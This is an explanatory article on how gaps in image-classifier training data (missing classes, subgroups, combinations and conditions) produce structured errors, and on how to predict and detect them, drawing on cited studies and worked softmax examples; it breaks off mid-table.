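# Why gaps in training data cause structured errors, and how to find and close them

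## What a gap in training data is and what makes its errors structured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog", "stop sign" or the digit 4. Engineers collect labelled examples, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. How the classifier handles a new picture therefore depends heavily on which pictures the engineers collected. If they left out a whole kind of picture that later turns up in use, the training data has a gap, and the classifier's mistakes tend to be concentrated on pictures of that kind.

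Clustered errors can be more dangerous than scattered ones. A car's camera system that misses nearly every pedestrian at night can be a greater hazard than one that misses one pedestrian in a hundred at random. Clustered errors can also be easier to fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, recommends working on systematic errors first because they share a cause, so one fix, such as adding examples of the neglected pattern, can resolve many failures. Random errors have no single root cause, and the guide treats them as the practical limit on a system's performance.

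### From picture to label

Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. The network first turns the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges, textures, shapes or whatever else helped during training. From the features it computes one raw score per label, the logit. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

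p(label k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose a classifier's logits for cat, dog and horse are 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier answers "cat", and its confidence is 93.6%, the probability of the label it chooses. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Confidence therefore measures how the chosen label scores relative to the other labels on the list.

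This sort of classifier is closed-set, meaning it can only output one of its training labels. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to classify cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network still processes the picture and divides 100% of the probability between "cat" and "dog".

Training computes a loss for each example, usually −log p(correct label), which is near zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. The total has one term per training example, so a picture that nobody collected adds no term, and training never directly corrects the network's answer to it. That answer is a by-product of fitting the other examples.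 The random starting weights and random order of the examples also affect it, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a kind of input that occurs in use but is absent, or almost absent, from the training data. A missing class is a label with no examples, such as 7 in a set of handwritten digits that has no 7s. A missing subgroup is part of a class that is otherwise present, such as white dogs when all the training dogs are black. A missing combination is subtler because each part is present. A set of coloured digits may have plenty of red digits and plenty of 7s but no red 7s. A missing condition is a setting that the data doesn't cover, such as night when the training pictures show hundreds of pedestrians, all by day.

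The categories can overlap. If the training data includes white cats but only dogs of other colors, white dogs are both a missing subgroup and a missing combination, because "white" and "dog" each appear but never together.

It helps to keep gaps apart from three other defects of training data. The nearest neighbour is rarity. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, draw the line formally. They describe an input by its core features, which make a dog a dog, and by attributes such as coat colour, which can vary while the label y stays the same. An attribute a is missing for a label when

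P(a | y, core features) = 0 in training, but P(a | y, core features) > 0 in use.

With a rare attribute, the training probability is small and still above zero. Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures that Yang and colleagues include, has 56 training images in its smallest group out of 4,795, or 1.2%. In another of their datasets, NICO++, the smallest group is empty. A developer can make 56 images count for more by showing them to the network more often. No such weighting helps an empty group. (Between zero and a handful of examples the line blurs in practice, hence the "almost none" in the definition.)

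Wrong labels are a different problem from gaps. If a tenth of the 7s are labelled "1", no 7s are missing, but some are annotated incorrectly. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists the two problems separately, noting that inputs far from the training data can receive stable but incorrect classifications, and that incorrect labelling then worsens the problem.

Finally, a dataset can simply be small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached an average accuracy of 94.4%. With a fixed 80% of the training images removed, accuracy was still 87.5%. Removing a whole class takes away only a tenth of the images, but a classifier that can choose only among the other nine labels will get every picture of that class wrong.

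### How a good test score hides a gap

Take a digit classifier that is 99% accurate on nine digits and never right on the 7. If the test set also lacks 7s, the score is 99%. On a balanced test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 per digit, the classifier gets 990 right for each of the nine digits and none of the 7s. That makes 8,910 correct answers, or 89.1%:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 0% = 89.1%

Of the 1,090 errors, 1,000 are 7s. Even the lower score understates the problem for people whose post codes contain many 7s. The score also depends on how common 7s are in the test. If they made up 1% of the images, overall accuracy would be 98.0%, which few developers would find alarming.

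The usual way of testing produces the misleading 99%. Developers gather one pool of examples, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts resemble each other, which is normally useful. But if the pool has no 7s, neither the training set nor the test set will have any, however often the pool is reshuffled. Rare inputs can at least appear in the test set. If the pool holds 20 white dogs and a fifth of the pool goes into the test set, about four of them will land there, which is enough to hint at a problem but hardly enough to measure it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test on held-out data from the training distribution supports promises only about future data from that same distribution.

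### Three tests of structure

"Structured" can mean that errors concentrate on identifiable inputs, lean towards particular wrong answers, or recur when someone retrains the model. Each property needs its own measurement, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

To see where errors fall, we can split the examples of a class by whether they have a given attribute, then compare the error rates of the two groups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a systematic failure as an error rate that is much higher with the attribute than without it. A slice is a describable subset of inputs, such as the examples that have the attribute. The same comparison works for whole classes. In the digit example, the error rate is 100% for 7s and 1% for the rest.

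**Which wrong answer comes out?** This test counts how often each wrong label appears within the slice. If the missing 7s were labelled as each of the other nine digits about equally often, the errors would pass the first test and fail this one. A real model's errors can be concentrated in a few labels. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) describes a detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and labels them, trained on pictures of diseased grapevines. On pictures of unfamiliar plants it produced 9,176 false detections. It labelled 5,379 of them as mosaic virus disease and 3,537 as botrytis, so two labels made up 97% of the total. Retraining without the mosaic virus class did not remove the skew, and false botrytis detections rose by 51%, to 5,350. Retraining with smaller boxes around the mosaic virus examples cut that label's false detections by two thirds.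 The skew seems to depend on how coarsely the annotators drew the boxes, but confirming this would require coarsening another class's boxes to see whether its false detections increase.

**Do the errors recur on retraining?** One can check by training the model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. According to D'Amour and colleagues, identically trained models should share a failure if a flaw in the data forces it, but the failure should vary with the seed if many different networks fit the data equally well. They trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4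 points. The failure recurred across the copies, but its severity depended on the seed.

Individual answers can vary much more than averages do. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in deliberately varied settings, the same copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, and two copies typically disagreed on 50.9% of the images. They still shared some errors. Two copies typically agreed on 49.1% of the images and can both have been right on at most about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

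Ordinary errors also recur across training runs, so recurrence in a suspected gap has to be compared with a baseline. Jordan ran the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times and found that each test image has its own error rate. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two outcomes were independent, and nearly all pairs of images behaved similarly. A single image that fails in most runs is therefore weak evidence of a gap, since it may just be a hard image. On test sets unlike the training data, the outcomes are not independent. Errors rise and fall together from run to run, and Jordan did not know why. A suspected gap is therefore better assessed by tracking the error rate and the mix of wrong answers for the whole slice across runs.

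The second and third tests have a common mathematical form. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts, error = bias² + variance, where bias is the tendency to pick one specific wrong answer and variance the tendency to pick inconsistently. Variance divided by total error gives a number between 0 and 1. If ten retrained networks all read red 7s as 1s with the same probabilities, it is 0, and if their errors are pure scatter it is 1. (Hägele and colleagues mostly study language models and vary the prompt and the sampling of answers for one fixed model. Retraining with new seeds is the older way to estimate the two parts, and the one that matters for gaps.)

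Unlike gaps, random label noise doesn't cause structured errors. Suppose that 20% of all digit labels are wrong and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. Then 80% of the 7s are still labelled "7", and each wrong label appears on only about 2.2% of them. A model that fits this data best still answers "7", but with less confidence, so the damage is mild and doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) reports that robust models tolerate this uniform noise, but that class-dependent noise, in which annotators tend to confuse one label with a particular other, can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20% at the same noise rate. Errors from class-dependent noise can pass all three tests even when the data has no gap, so structured errors are a reason to look for a gap but don't prove that one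 exists.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A classifier gives low-confidence answers to some unfamiliar inputs, but not all. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls an error made with low confidence a known unknown, and an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence an unknown unknown. Checking only the low-confidence answers will miss the unknown unknowns.

Their main case was a classifier for hate speech on web pages. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier is right on 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who checks pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and about 1,000 of the pages read will be harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Reviewers usually save effort by checking the pages on which the classifier has low confidence. This finds more errors per hour, but they are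 cases that the classifier nearly got right. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid members of the public to find pages that fooled the classifier, with a larger reward for a more confident mistake. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence. A new model could learn to sort the collected cases fairly well, which suggests that they came from coherent regions that the original classifier had missed, rather than being isolated oddities.

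The white dog example shows how such a region can arise. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats that calls a white dog a cat with high confidence. Because colour alone separated the two animals perfectly in training, a white coat can produce a large logit for "cat" and a small one for "dog". Softmax turns that difference into high confidence, and no training example penalised it. Depth may add to the problem, since Gawlikowski and colleagues note that deeper networks tend to be overconfident in general.

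But a gap does not always produce an unknown unknown. If a 7 looks half like a 1 and half like a 9, the classifier may split the probability between those two digits and give an answer with low confidence. A network that happened to learn the shape of a dog's muzzle as well as the colour of its coat may classify the white dog correctly.

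## Predicting the errors when a whole class is missing

A digit classifier whose training data had no 7s will get nearly every 7 wrong. Predicting which wrong digit it will choose, and how confidently, is harder. Researchers have proposed two predictions. One is that the classifier gives a 7 the label of the digit most like it, perhaps 1 or 9. The other is that its output moves towards the label frequencies of the training data, so the most common digit is the most likely answer. Experiments support both, though mostly for different kinds of input, and the arithmetic of the classifier's last layer helps explain why.

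### A label without an output, or without examples

Some developers build the list of labels from the data, for instance one label per folder of images. Without a folder of 7s, their digit classifier has nine outputs and mislabels every 7, however well training goes. Other developers fix the list in advance. A postcode reader built this way would have ten outputs even if someone forgot to collect 7s, so it could output "7" despite having no training examples of that digit.

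The training rule determines what happens to a class that is missing from the data. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) derive this in *MAP* for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while the data stays on each device. A specialised hospital, for example, treats only some of the diseases that the shared model has to cover, so its training data lacks some classes.

The last layer of the network holds a list of weights w(c) for each label c. The earlier layers turn picture i into a list of features hᵢ, and the label's logit is w(c) · hᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries. (Most networks also add a constant to each logit, the bias, which Li and colleagues leave out.) Written out in full, the loss −log p(y) for a picture with correct label y is

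−w(y) · h + log [exp(w(1) · h) + … + exp(w(n) · h)]

The slope of this loss with respect to w(c) is (p(c) − 1)h if c is the correct label and p(c)h if it is not. Training moves the weights a step in the opposite direction. Summed over all the pictures, the update is

w(c) ← w(c) + η Σ [1 − pᵢ(c)] hᵢ − η Σ pᵢ(c) hᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The first sum runs over the pictures of class c and moves the weights towards their features. The second sum runs over all other pictures and moves the weights away from their features, most strongly for pictures to which the network wrongly gives c a high probability.

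If class c is missing, the first sum is empty, and the update shrinks to

w(c) ← w(c) − η Σ pᵢ(c) hᵢ

Without 7s in the data, training only pushes the weights for "7" away from the features of other digits and never pulls them toward the features of a 7. Each 7 would also have pushed the weights for "1" and "9" away from its features. Without that push, the logits for "1" and "9" on a 7 are higher than they would otherwise be.

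The first training step can be worked out by hand for a model with three labels, A, B and C, two features, all weights at zero and a learning rate of 1. The training data has one A at (1, 0), one B at (0, 1) and no C. With zero weights, every label starts with probability 1/3 on both examples. A's weights gain 2/3 of (1, 0) from the A example and lose 1/3 of (0, 1) from the B example, which makes them (2/3, −1/3). B's weights become (−1/3, 2/3) in the same way. C's weights lose 1/3 of each example and become (−1/3, −1/3).

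Now a C arrives with features (0.9, 0.3), so it resembles A more than B. Its logits are 0.5 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.4 for C, and the correct label comes last:

| Training | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no C in the data | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| Two steps, no C in the data | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| One step, with this C in the data | 39% | 22% | 39% |

A second step widens A's lead. If the training data had included this C, A and C would have been tied after one step. A's logit would then have been 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the 0.3 difference comes entirely from the downward push that A's weights did not receive.

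If the starting weights are zero, the missing label almost never wins. For each picture, the pull on the correct label equals the combined pushes on all the others, so the logits for any input sum to zero. Many networks also pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If no feature is negative, the missing label's logit can't rise above zero, and some other logit must be at least as high. Real networks start from small random weights, and training changes the features as well as the last layer, so this is a strong tendency rather than a guarantee. Without the ReLU, the missing label can win more easily. In the example above, an input at (−1, −1) lies opposite both training pictures and would get 58% for C.

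Whether the missing label has an output makes little difference when predicting which wrong answer the classifier will give. A classifier with outputs for only A and B gives 65% and 35% after the same step, the same ratio as 51% to 28%. However, an unused output leaves open the possibility of recovering the label later.

### The student network that recognised an omitted 3

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this analysis. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a network on pictures that included no 3s, and it still recognised most 3s.

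They used distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities given by a larger one, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information. For example, the teacher might give one picture of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another picture of a 2 the reverse. So that such small probabilities affect the student's training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. For the logits 5, 2 and 1 in the earlier cat, dog and horse example, T = 20 changes the probabilities from 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% to about 37%, 32% and 31%.

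The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and trained on all 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test pictures. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation at T = 20.

Hinton and colleagues then left every 3 out of the pictures used for distillation. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, so it still read 87% of the 3s correctly. They traced most of the errors to a single number, the bias for "3", which was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, so the student now read 98.6% of the 3s correctly. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. Adding 3.5 to a logit multiplies that label's odds against any other label by about 33, so the student presumably misread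 some of those digits as 3s. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so they needed labelled 3s to find it.

A student distilled using only 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test set. Lowering its biases for "7" and "8" by 7.6 reduced the error to 13.2%. A model trained in the ordinary way on those two digits could not have classified much more than a fifth of the test set correctly.

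But the teacher had trained on thousands of 3s. With plain labels, the target for a missing label is zero on every picture, which is why its weights only receive pushes. In distillation the target is the teacher's probability tᵢ(c), and the update becomes

w(c) ← w(c) + (η/T) Σ [tᵢ(c) − pᵢ(c)] hᵢ

The bracket is positive whenever the teacher gives an 8 or a 2 a higher probability of being a 3 than the student does, so training updates the weights for "3" even though the data has no 3s. The bias for "3" follows the same rule with the feature set to 1. It settles where the student's average probability for "3" matches the teacher's average on pictures that are not 3s. That average is far too low for a test set where one picture in ten is a 3.

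*Subclass Distillation* (2020) explains the omitted 3 in the same way and reports a stranger case, in which a student had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 without being told which group any picture belonged to. The teacher divided each group into five subclasses, and the student learned only the relative probabilities of the subclasses within each group. It still had an error rate of just 2.06%, against 1.57% for a student of the same design that had the correct labels. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that students trained on plain MNIST digits also took on their teacher's behaviour on coloured ones.

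A developer who distils an existing model may have a smaller gap than the dataset suggests. But *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found that distillation with unrelated pictures works only if the pictures are balanced across the teacher's labels. These distillation results also give no reason to expect a classifier trained from scratch on plain labels to recognise a digit missing from its data.

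### Evidence for the nearest class

The best evidence for the nearest-class forecast is a by-product of research on class unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if one class had never been in its data, for example after a privacy request. Researchers judge the result against a model retrained from scratch without that class.

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with one class left out each time. The retrained networks averaged 94.8% accuracy on the other nine classes and 0% on the missing one. The network trained without automobiles classified most automobiles as trucks. Label frequency can't explain this, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class.

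They also measured how closely a missing class resembles its nearest neighbour. They trained a small classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes using only the network's truck logit, and it accepted 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. The figure was 74.6% for 8s accepted as 3s in MNIST and 74.9% for beavers accepted as shrews in CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. The share of pictures that received the neighbour's label can differ from these percentages, because a beaver can have a shrew logit typical of shrews and a still higher logit for another class.

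The figures varied by only one or two percentage points across three retrained networks, so the lean towards one neighbour recurs on retraining. It also appears in VGG19, an older design than ResNet18. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the same measure was 94.1% for VGG19 and 95.3% for ResNet18.

Plots of the features suggest how this happens. Automobiles and trucks form separate clusters in a network trained on all ten classes, but the clusters merge in the network trained without automobiles. That network's loss had no term that rewarded keeping them apart.

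A simple way to predict the wrong answers is to take the output of a network that did train on the class, delete the class's probability and rescale the rest to sum to one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that this understates how strongly the errors skew toward similar classes. They propose multiplying each rescaled probability by exp(βs), where s is the label's similarity to the missing class and β sets the strength of the correction, then rescaling again. For example, suppose the rescaled probabilities for an automobile are 50% truck, 30% ship and 20% cat, with invented similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 2, they become about 78%, 17% and 4%.

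The method needs a sensible β, which is hard to choose from the similarities alone. When the researchers compared the weights for "automobile" with those for other labels, the similarity was 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. Truck correctly ranks first, but its lead of 0.015 doesn't show how strongly the retrained network would favour it.

Sometimes a class has more than one near neighbour. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) gives an example with four round clusters of points, centred on the corners of a square. When the researchers retrained a small network without the top right cluster, the network assigned that cluster's region to the closest classes. The top left and bottom right clusters are equally close, so we should expect two common wrong answers. Errors on real classes can scatter more widely. After Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made a CIFAR-100 model unlearn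 willow trees, it labelled 25% of them palm tree, 17% forest and 14% oak tree, and gave the remaining 44% other labels.

That last result comes from an unlearned model, which is weaker evidence than a retrained one. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) notes that some unlearning methods move the classifier's boundaries but leave the class separable in the features. On the truck test, one popular method scored 6.5%, against 90.1% for retraining. The willow-tree model used the researchers' own method, which scored 83.6% on that test, much closer to retraining.

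### Evidence for the label frequencies

The rival forecast starts from the probabilities that would minimise a network's training loss if it had to give the same ones for every picture. Suppose that a fraction f(k) of the training pictures has label k, and the network always gives that label probability q(k). Its average loss is −Σ f(k) log q(k), which is lowest when q(k) = f(k), so the best constant probabilities are the label frequencies. For a training set with 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses, the network would give every picture a 60% probability of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a horse.

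Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution and propose that a network's output tends to revert to it as inputs become less like the training data. A missing label has a frequency of zero, so full reversion would give it no probability. If 7 were missing from an otherwise balanced set of digits, an image of a 7 would get about 11% for each of the other nine, with no favourite. Under the nearest-class forecast, one class would be a clear favourite, often with high confidence. The difference matters for rejecting unknown classes, since a flat output is much easier to catch than a confident mistake.

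Kang and colleagues think this happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond mainly to a few patterns common in the training data. The features of an unfamiliar picture match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks through the later layers, leaving mostly the biases. They checked what the networks would output if the signal late in the network were zero, and the result closely matched the label frequencies.

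Suppose the biases alone would give 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% horse, and a picture adds 3 to the logit for "dog". The output is then about 90% dog. If the picture is so unusual that it adds only 0.3, the output is 54% cat and 37% dog.

To test the idea, the researchers trained models on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Most had category labels, and two of the image sets had numerical targets, such as a person's age. They then evaluated the models on shifted inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar each shifted set was by how well a separate small classifier could distinguish it from the training data. The more unfamiliar the set, the closer the models' outputs came to the optimal constant solution, across several architectures and three loss functions. The Amazon test is less convincing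 because the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model's confidence tends to be lower on those anyway.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits with small adversarial changes, which are designed to cause errors, the outputs moved further from the label frequencies, and the signals inside the network grew instead of shrinking. The second exception was a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. It reverted as expected when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise raised its estimates. They suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

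None of these experiments had a missing class, since a rotated 6 is still a 6 and the networks had trained on 6s. Extending the result to missing classes requires evidence from pictures of unknown classes. Some exists for training sets in which a few classes are much more common than the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers trained on such sets often assign pictures of unknown classes to the most common training classes, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (2023) shows that methods for detecting unknown pictures fail on imbalanced data if they assume that such a picture is equally likely to receive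 any label.

Class frequency can also affect predictions through the weights, even when the input still carries a signal. If we repeat the one-step example with three copies of A and one of B, the weights become (2, −1/3) for A and (−1, 2/3) for B. An example of C at (0.3, 0.9) clearly resembles B more than A, yet A and B tie with logits of 0.3. In the original example, with equal numbers of A and B, B would have received a probability of 51% and A 28%. Longer training probably weakens this effect, because each example changes the weights less as the network fits it.

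### Near and distant inputs

With the bias included, the logit for a label is w(c) · h + b(c). Only the first term depends on the picture. An ordinary photograph of a car shares edges, wheels and backgrounds with the trucks in the training data, so the first term is large and the model usually predicts the nearest class. If the features shrink, as Kang and colleagues found for many corrupted pictures, the biases determine the prediction. The nearest class is therefore the better default forecast for a missing class of normal, clear pictures, with an allowance for very common labels. Label frequencies deserve more weight when the input is also badly degraded or comes from a different kind of source.

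*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the distant case for models that classify rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows supplied at the same time. Under an assumption about how such a model weighs the labelled rows, every sufficiently distant input gets the same prediction. The model's accuracy on those inputs is then the share of them that have the predicted label.

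However, distance does not always flatten the output. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so their formulas continue indefinitely, and a classifier's confidence can keep growing with distance. Multiplying the features (0.9, 0.3) in the first worked example by ten raises A's probability from 51% to 99.7%, while dividing them by ten gives the three labels 35%, 33% and 32%. The effect of an unfamiliar input on confidence therefore depends on whether it makes the features larger or smaller.

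Rocha and colleagues accept the findings of Kang and colleagues and give three reasons for the difference. Softmax probabilities can't grow without limit, normalisation layers keep the signals inside a network within bounds, and when distant inputs have very many dimensions, the output tends to depend on little more than the bias. They restrict their claim that errors keep growing to networks that output unbounded numbers and have no normalisation. One such network learned x² from values of x between −3 and 3, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without it. For photographs, it may also matter that pixel brightness has a fixed range, which limits how much a picture can differ from the training pictures.

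A replication study complicates both forecasts. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They gave their networks 1,000 CIFAR-100 images of unfamiliar things and 1,000 images of random noise. The networks spread the unfamiliar images over many labels but labelled all the noise images as birds, deer or frogs. None of these was the most common class, which the base-rate forecast would have suggested.

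The noise result is hard to interpret because the study was about a training method that adds noise pictures to the rarer classes, so a network trained that way had already seen noise. The spread of the other pictures is weaker evidence against the nearest-class forecast than it seems, because they came from 100 different classes and would spread out even if the network mostly gave each class its own nearest label. But Lee and Lee also plotted the features of 50 pictures from a single unfamiliar class, and these too scattered among several known classes. Unlike automobiles, then, some missing classes have no single dominant wrong answer.

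### Naming the nearest class in advance

A forecast is useful only if someone can name the nearest class before seeing the errors. In *ClassSim*, Arino and Kikuta (2018) define the similarity of two classes by how often trained classifiers confuse them. If a classifier labels 12% of 7s as "1" and 4% of 1s as "7", the similarity is the average, 8%. On 11,803 web images in 16 classes, the method matched buildings with city, sky with clouds, and both Boeing airliners and helicopters with F-16 fighter jets.

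All of those classes were present in training, so the method does not apply directly to a class that was absent. A developer can instead use the confusion rates of another model that was trained on the missing class, perhaps with a public dataset. The automobile example suggests that these rates will identify the right neighbour but understate how many errors go to it. A developer with a few pictures of the missing class can run them through the classifier and measure the errors directly. Without such a model or any pictures, the developer has to ask people which classes look alike.

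Human predictions of these errors are least reliable when no similar class remains. *NOVO* (2025) describes an unlearning method tested on 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes. After unlearning, the model mostly confused aquatic mammals with fish, and large carnivores with large omnivores and herbivores, as one would expect. But it mostly confused people with non-insect invertebrates, a group that includes crabs and snails. A retrained model might have chosen differently, but in such a case a forecaster would do better to list several possible labels than to commit to one.

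## Predicting the errors when a colour, combination or scene is missing

A missing combination, unlike a missing class, doesn't always cause errors. If only red 7s are missing, a classifier may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it learned to identify digits by shape or by colour. To predict its errors, we have to predict which features it will rely on.

### Shortcuts that cost nothing in training

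Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell 1s from 7s, and every 1 in the training data is red and every 7 is green. Two cells in the table of shapes and colours are empty:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | In the training data | Empty. Colour rule: "7" (wrong). Shape rule: "1" (right) |
| **7** | Empty. Colour rule: "1" (wrong). Shape rule: "7" (right) | In the training data |

The colour rule answers "1" for red and "7" for green, while the shape rule goes by the strokes. Both are right on every training picture, so nothing penalises the classifier for using colour. In use, the colour rule fails on green 1s and red 7s, and its wrong answer is always the digit that had that colour in training. On a test with equally many pictures in each cell, it scores 50%, with every error in the two empty cells. Colour is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training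 data but not in general. (If the job were to name the colour, shape would be the shortcut.)

A small linear model shows why colour can outweigh shape. Shape is coded as +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 7. Colour is coded as +3 for red and −3 for green, on the assumption that colour gives the stronger signal. The model computes the score w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour and outputs "1" if the score is positive. Training moves each weight in proportion to its feature, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ is always three times w₁. Colour then contributes nine times as much to the score as shape, because it has three times the weight and three times the signal.

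Once the score for a red 1 reaches 5, the model gives "1" a probability of 99.3%. For a red 7, the shape part changes sign and the score is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the model answers "1" with 98.2% confidence. This confident error is an unknown unknown, like the white dog that a model called a cat. If the colour and shape signals were equally strong, the score for a red 7 would be zero and each digit would get 50%.

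If we now add green 1s to the training data, only red 7s are missing. The colour rule is wrong on the green 1s, and with enough training the colour weight becomes negligible compared with the shape weight. The model then gets red 7s right without having seen any. But a neural network can combine features in more complicated ways. It could learn to call every red digit a 1 and use shape only for green digits, which fits all three combinations in the training data but fails on red 7s. We can only find out by experiment which of these a real network learns.

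### What happens on larger grids

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tests this on larger tables. Each of two attributes has n values, and each value appears in exactly k combinations in the training data. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, red might appear with 0 and 3, green with 3 and 6, and blue with 6 and 0, which leaves red 6, green 0 and blue 3 for the test. In general, the network trains on nk combinations and is tested on the other n(n − k).

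They used five main datasets:

- coloured MNIST digits
- dSprites, which has flat hearts of different sizes and orientations
- Shapes3D, which has rendered solids of different sizes and hues
- PUG, which has rendered animals against different backgrounds
- FSprites, a set of abstract outlines that they made themselves

Each combination had many images, which varied in other ways, such as position. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, to name both attributes. They kept the version from the training run that did best on the unseen combinations. A developer couldn't do this without labelled examples of those combinations, so the results are probably optimistic.

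With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen. On unseen combinations, their accuracy at naming the digit fell to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This suggests that the networks had learned something misleading, perhaps that each colour rules out the one digit it never appeared with.

But in each dataset at least one attribute lost little accuracy, with falls ranging from 3% for orientation in FSprites to 17% for hue in Shapes3D. Knowing which attribute fails can therefore help us predict the errors. If a network still names the colour of unseen combinations correctly but gets the digit wrong, it is probably using colour to help decide the digit. We should then expect it to label an unseen red 7 as some digit that was red in training.

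**Do more images help?** Uselis and colleagues used four times as much training data, for instance 30,000 images instead of 7,500 on coloured MNIST, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. This was a harsh test because k = 1. If every red digit is a 0 and every 0 is red, no number of such images can show the network which label refers to the colour. But extra images didn't help on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, with k = 2 either.

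Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. On coloured MNIST with 60,000 training images, accuracy rose from 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours to 95.1% when it appeared in eight. Some tasks were still hard. On FSprites, with 13 of 14 combinations per value in training, the ResNet-50 reached only 80.1%. A vision transformer, the main alternative to this kind of network, reached 66.0%, which fell to 57.3% after the researchers doubled its training images.

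The features inside the networks changed as well. Uselis and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features, using examples of every combination, to check whether the features contained the attributes at all. They also measured how much of the variation in the features they could explain by adding one vector for the first attribute to one for the second, a share known as R². They describe three phases:

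| Combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
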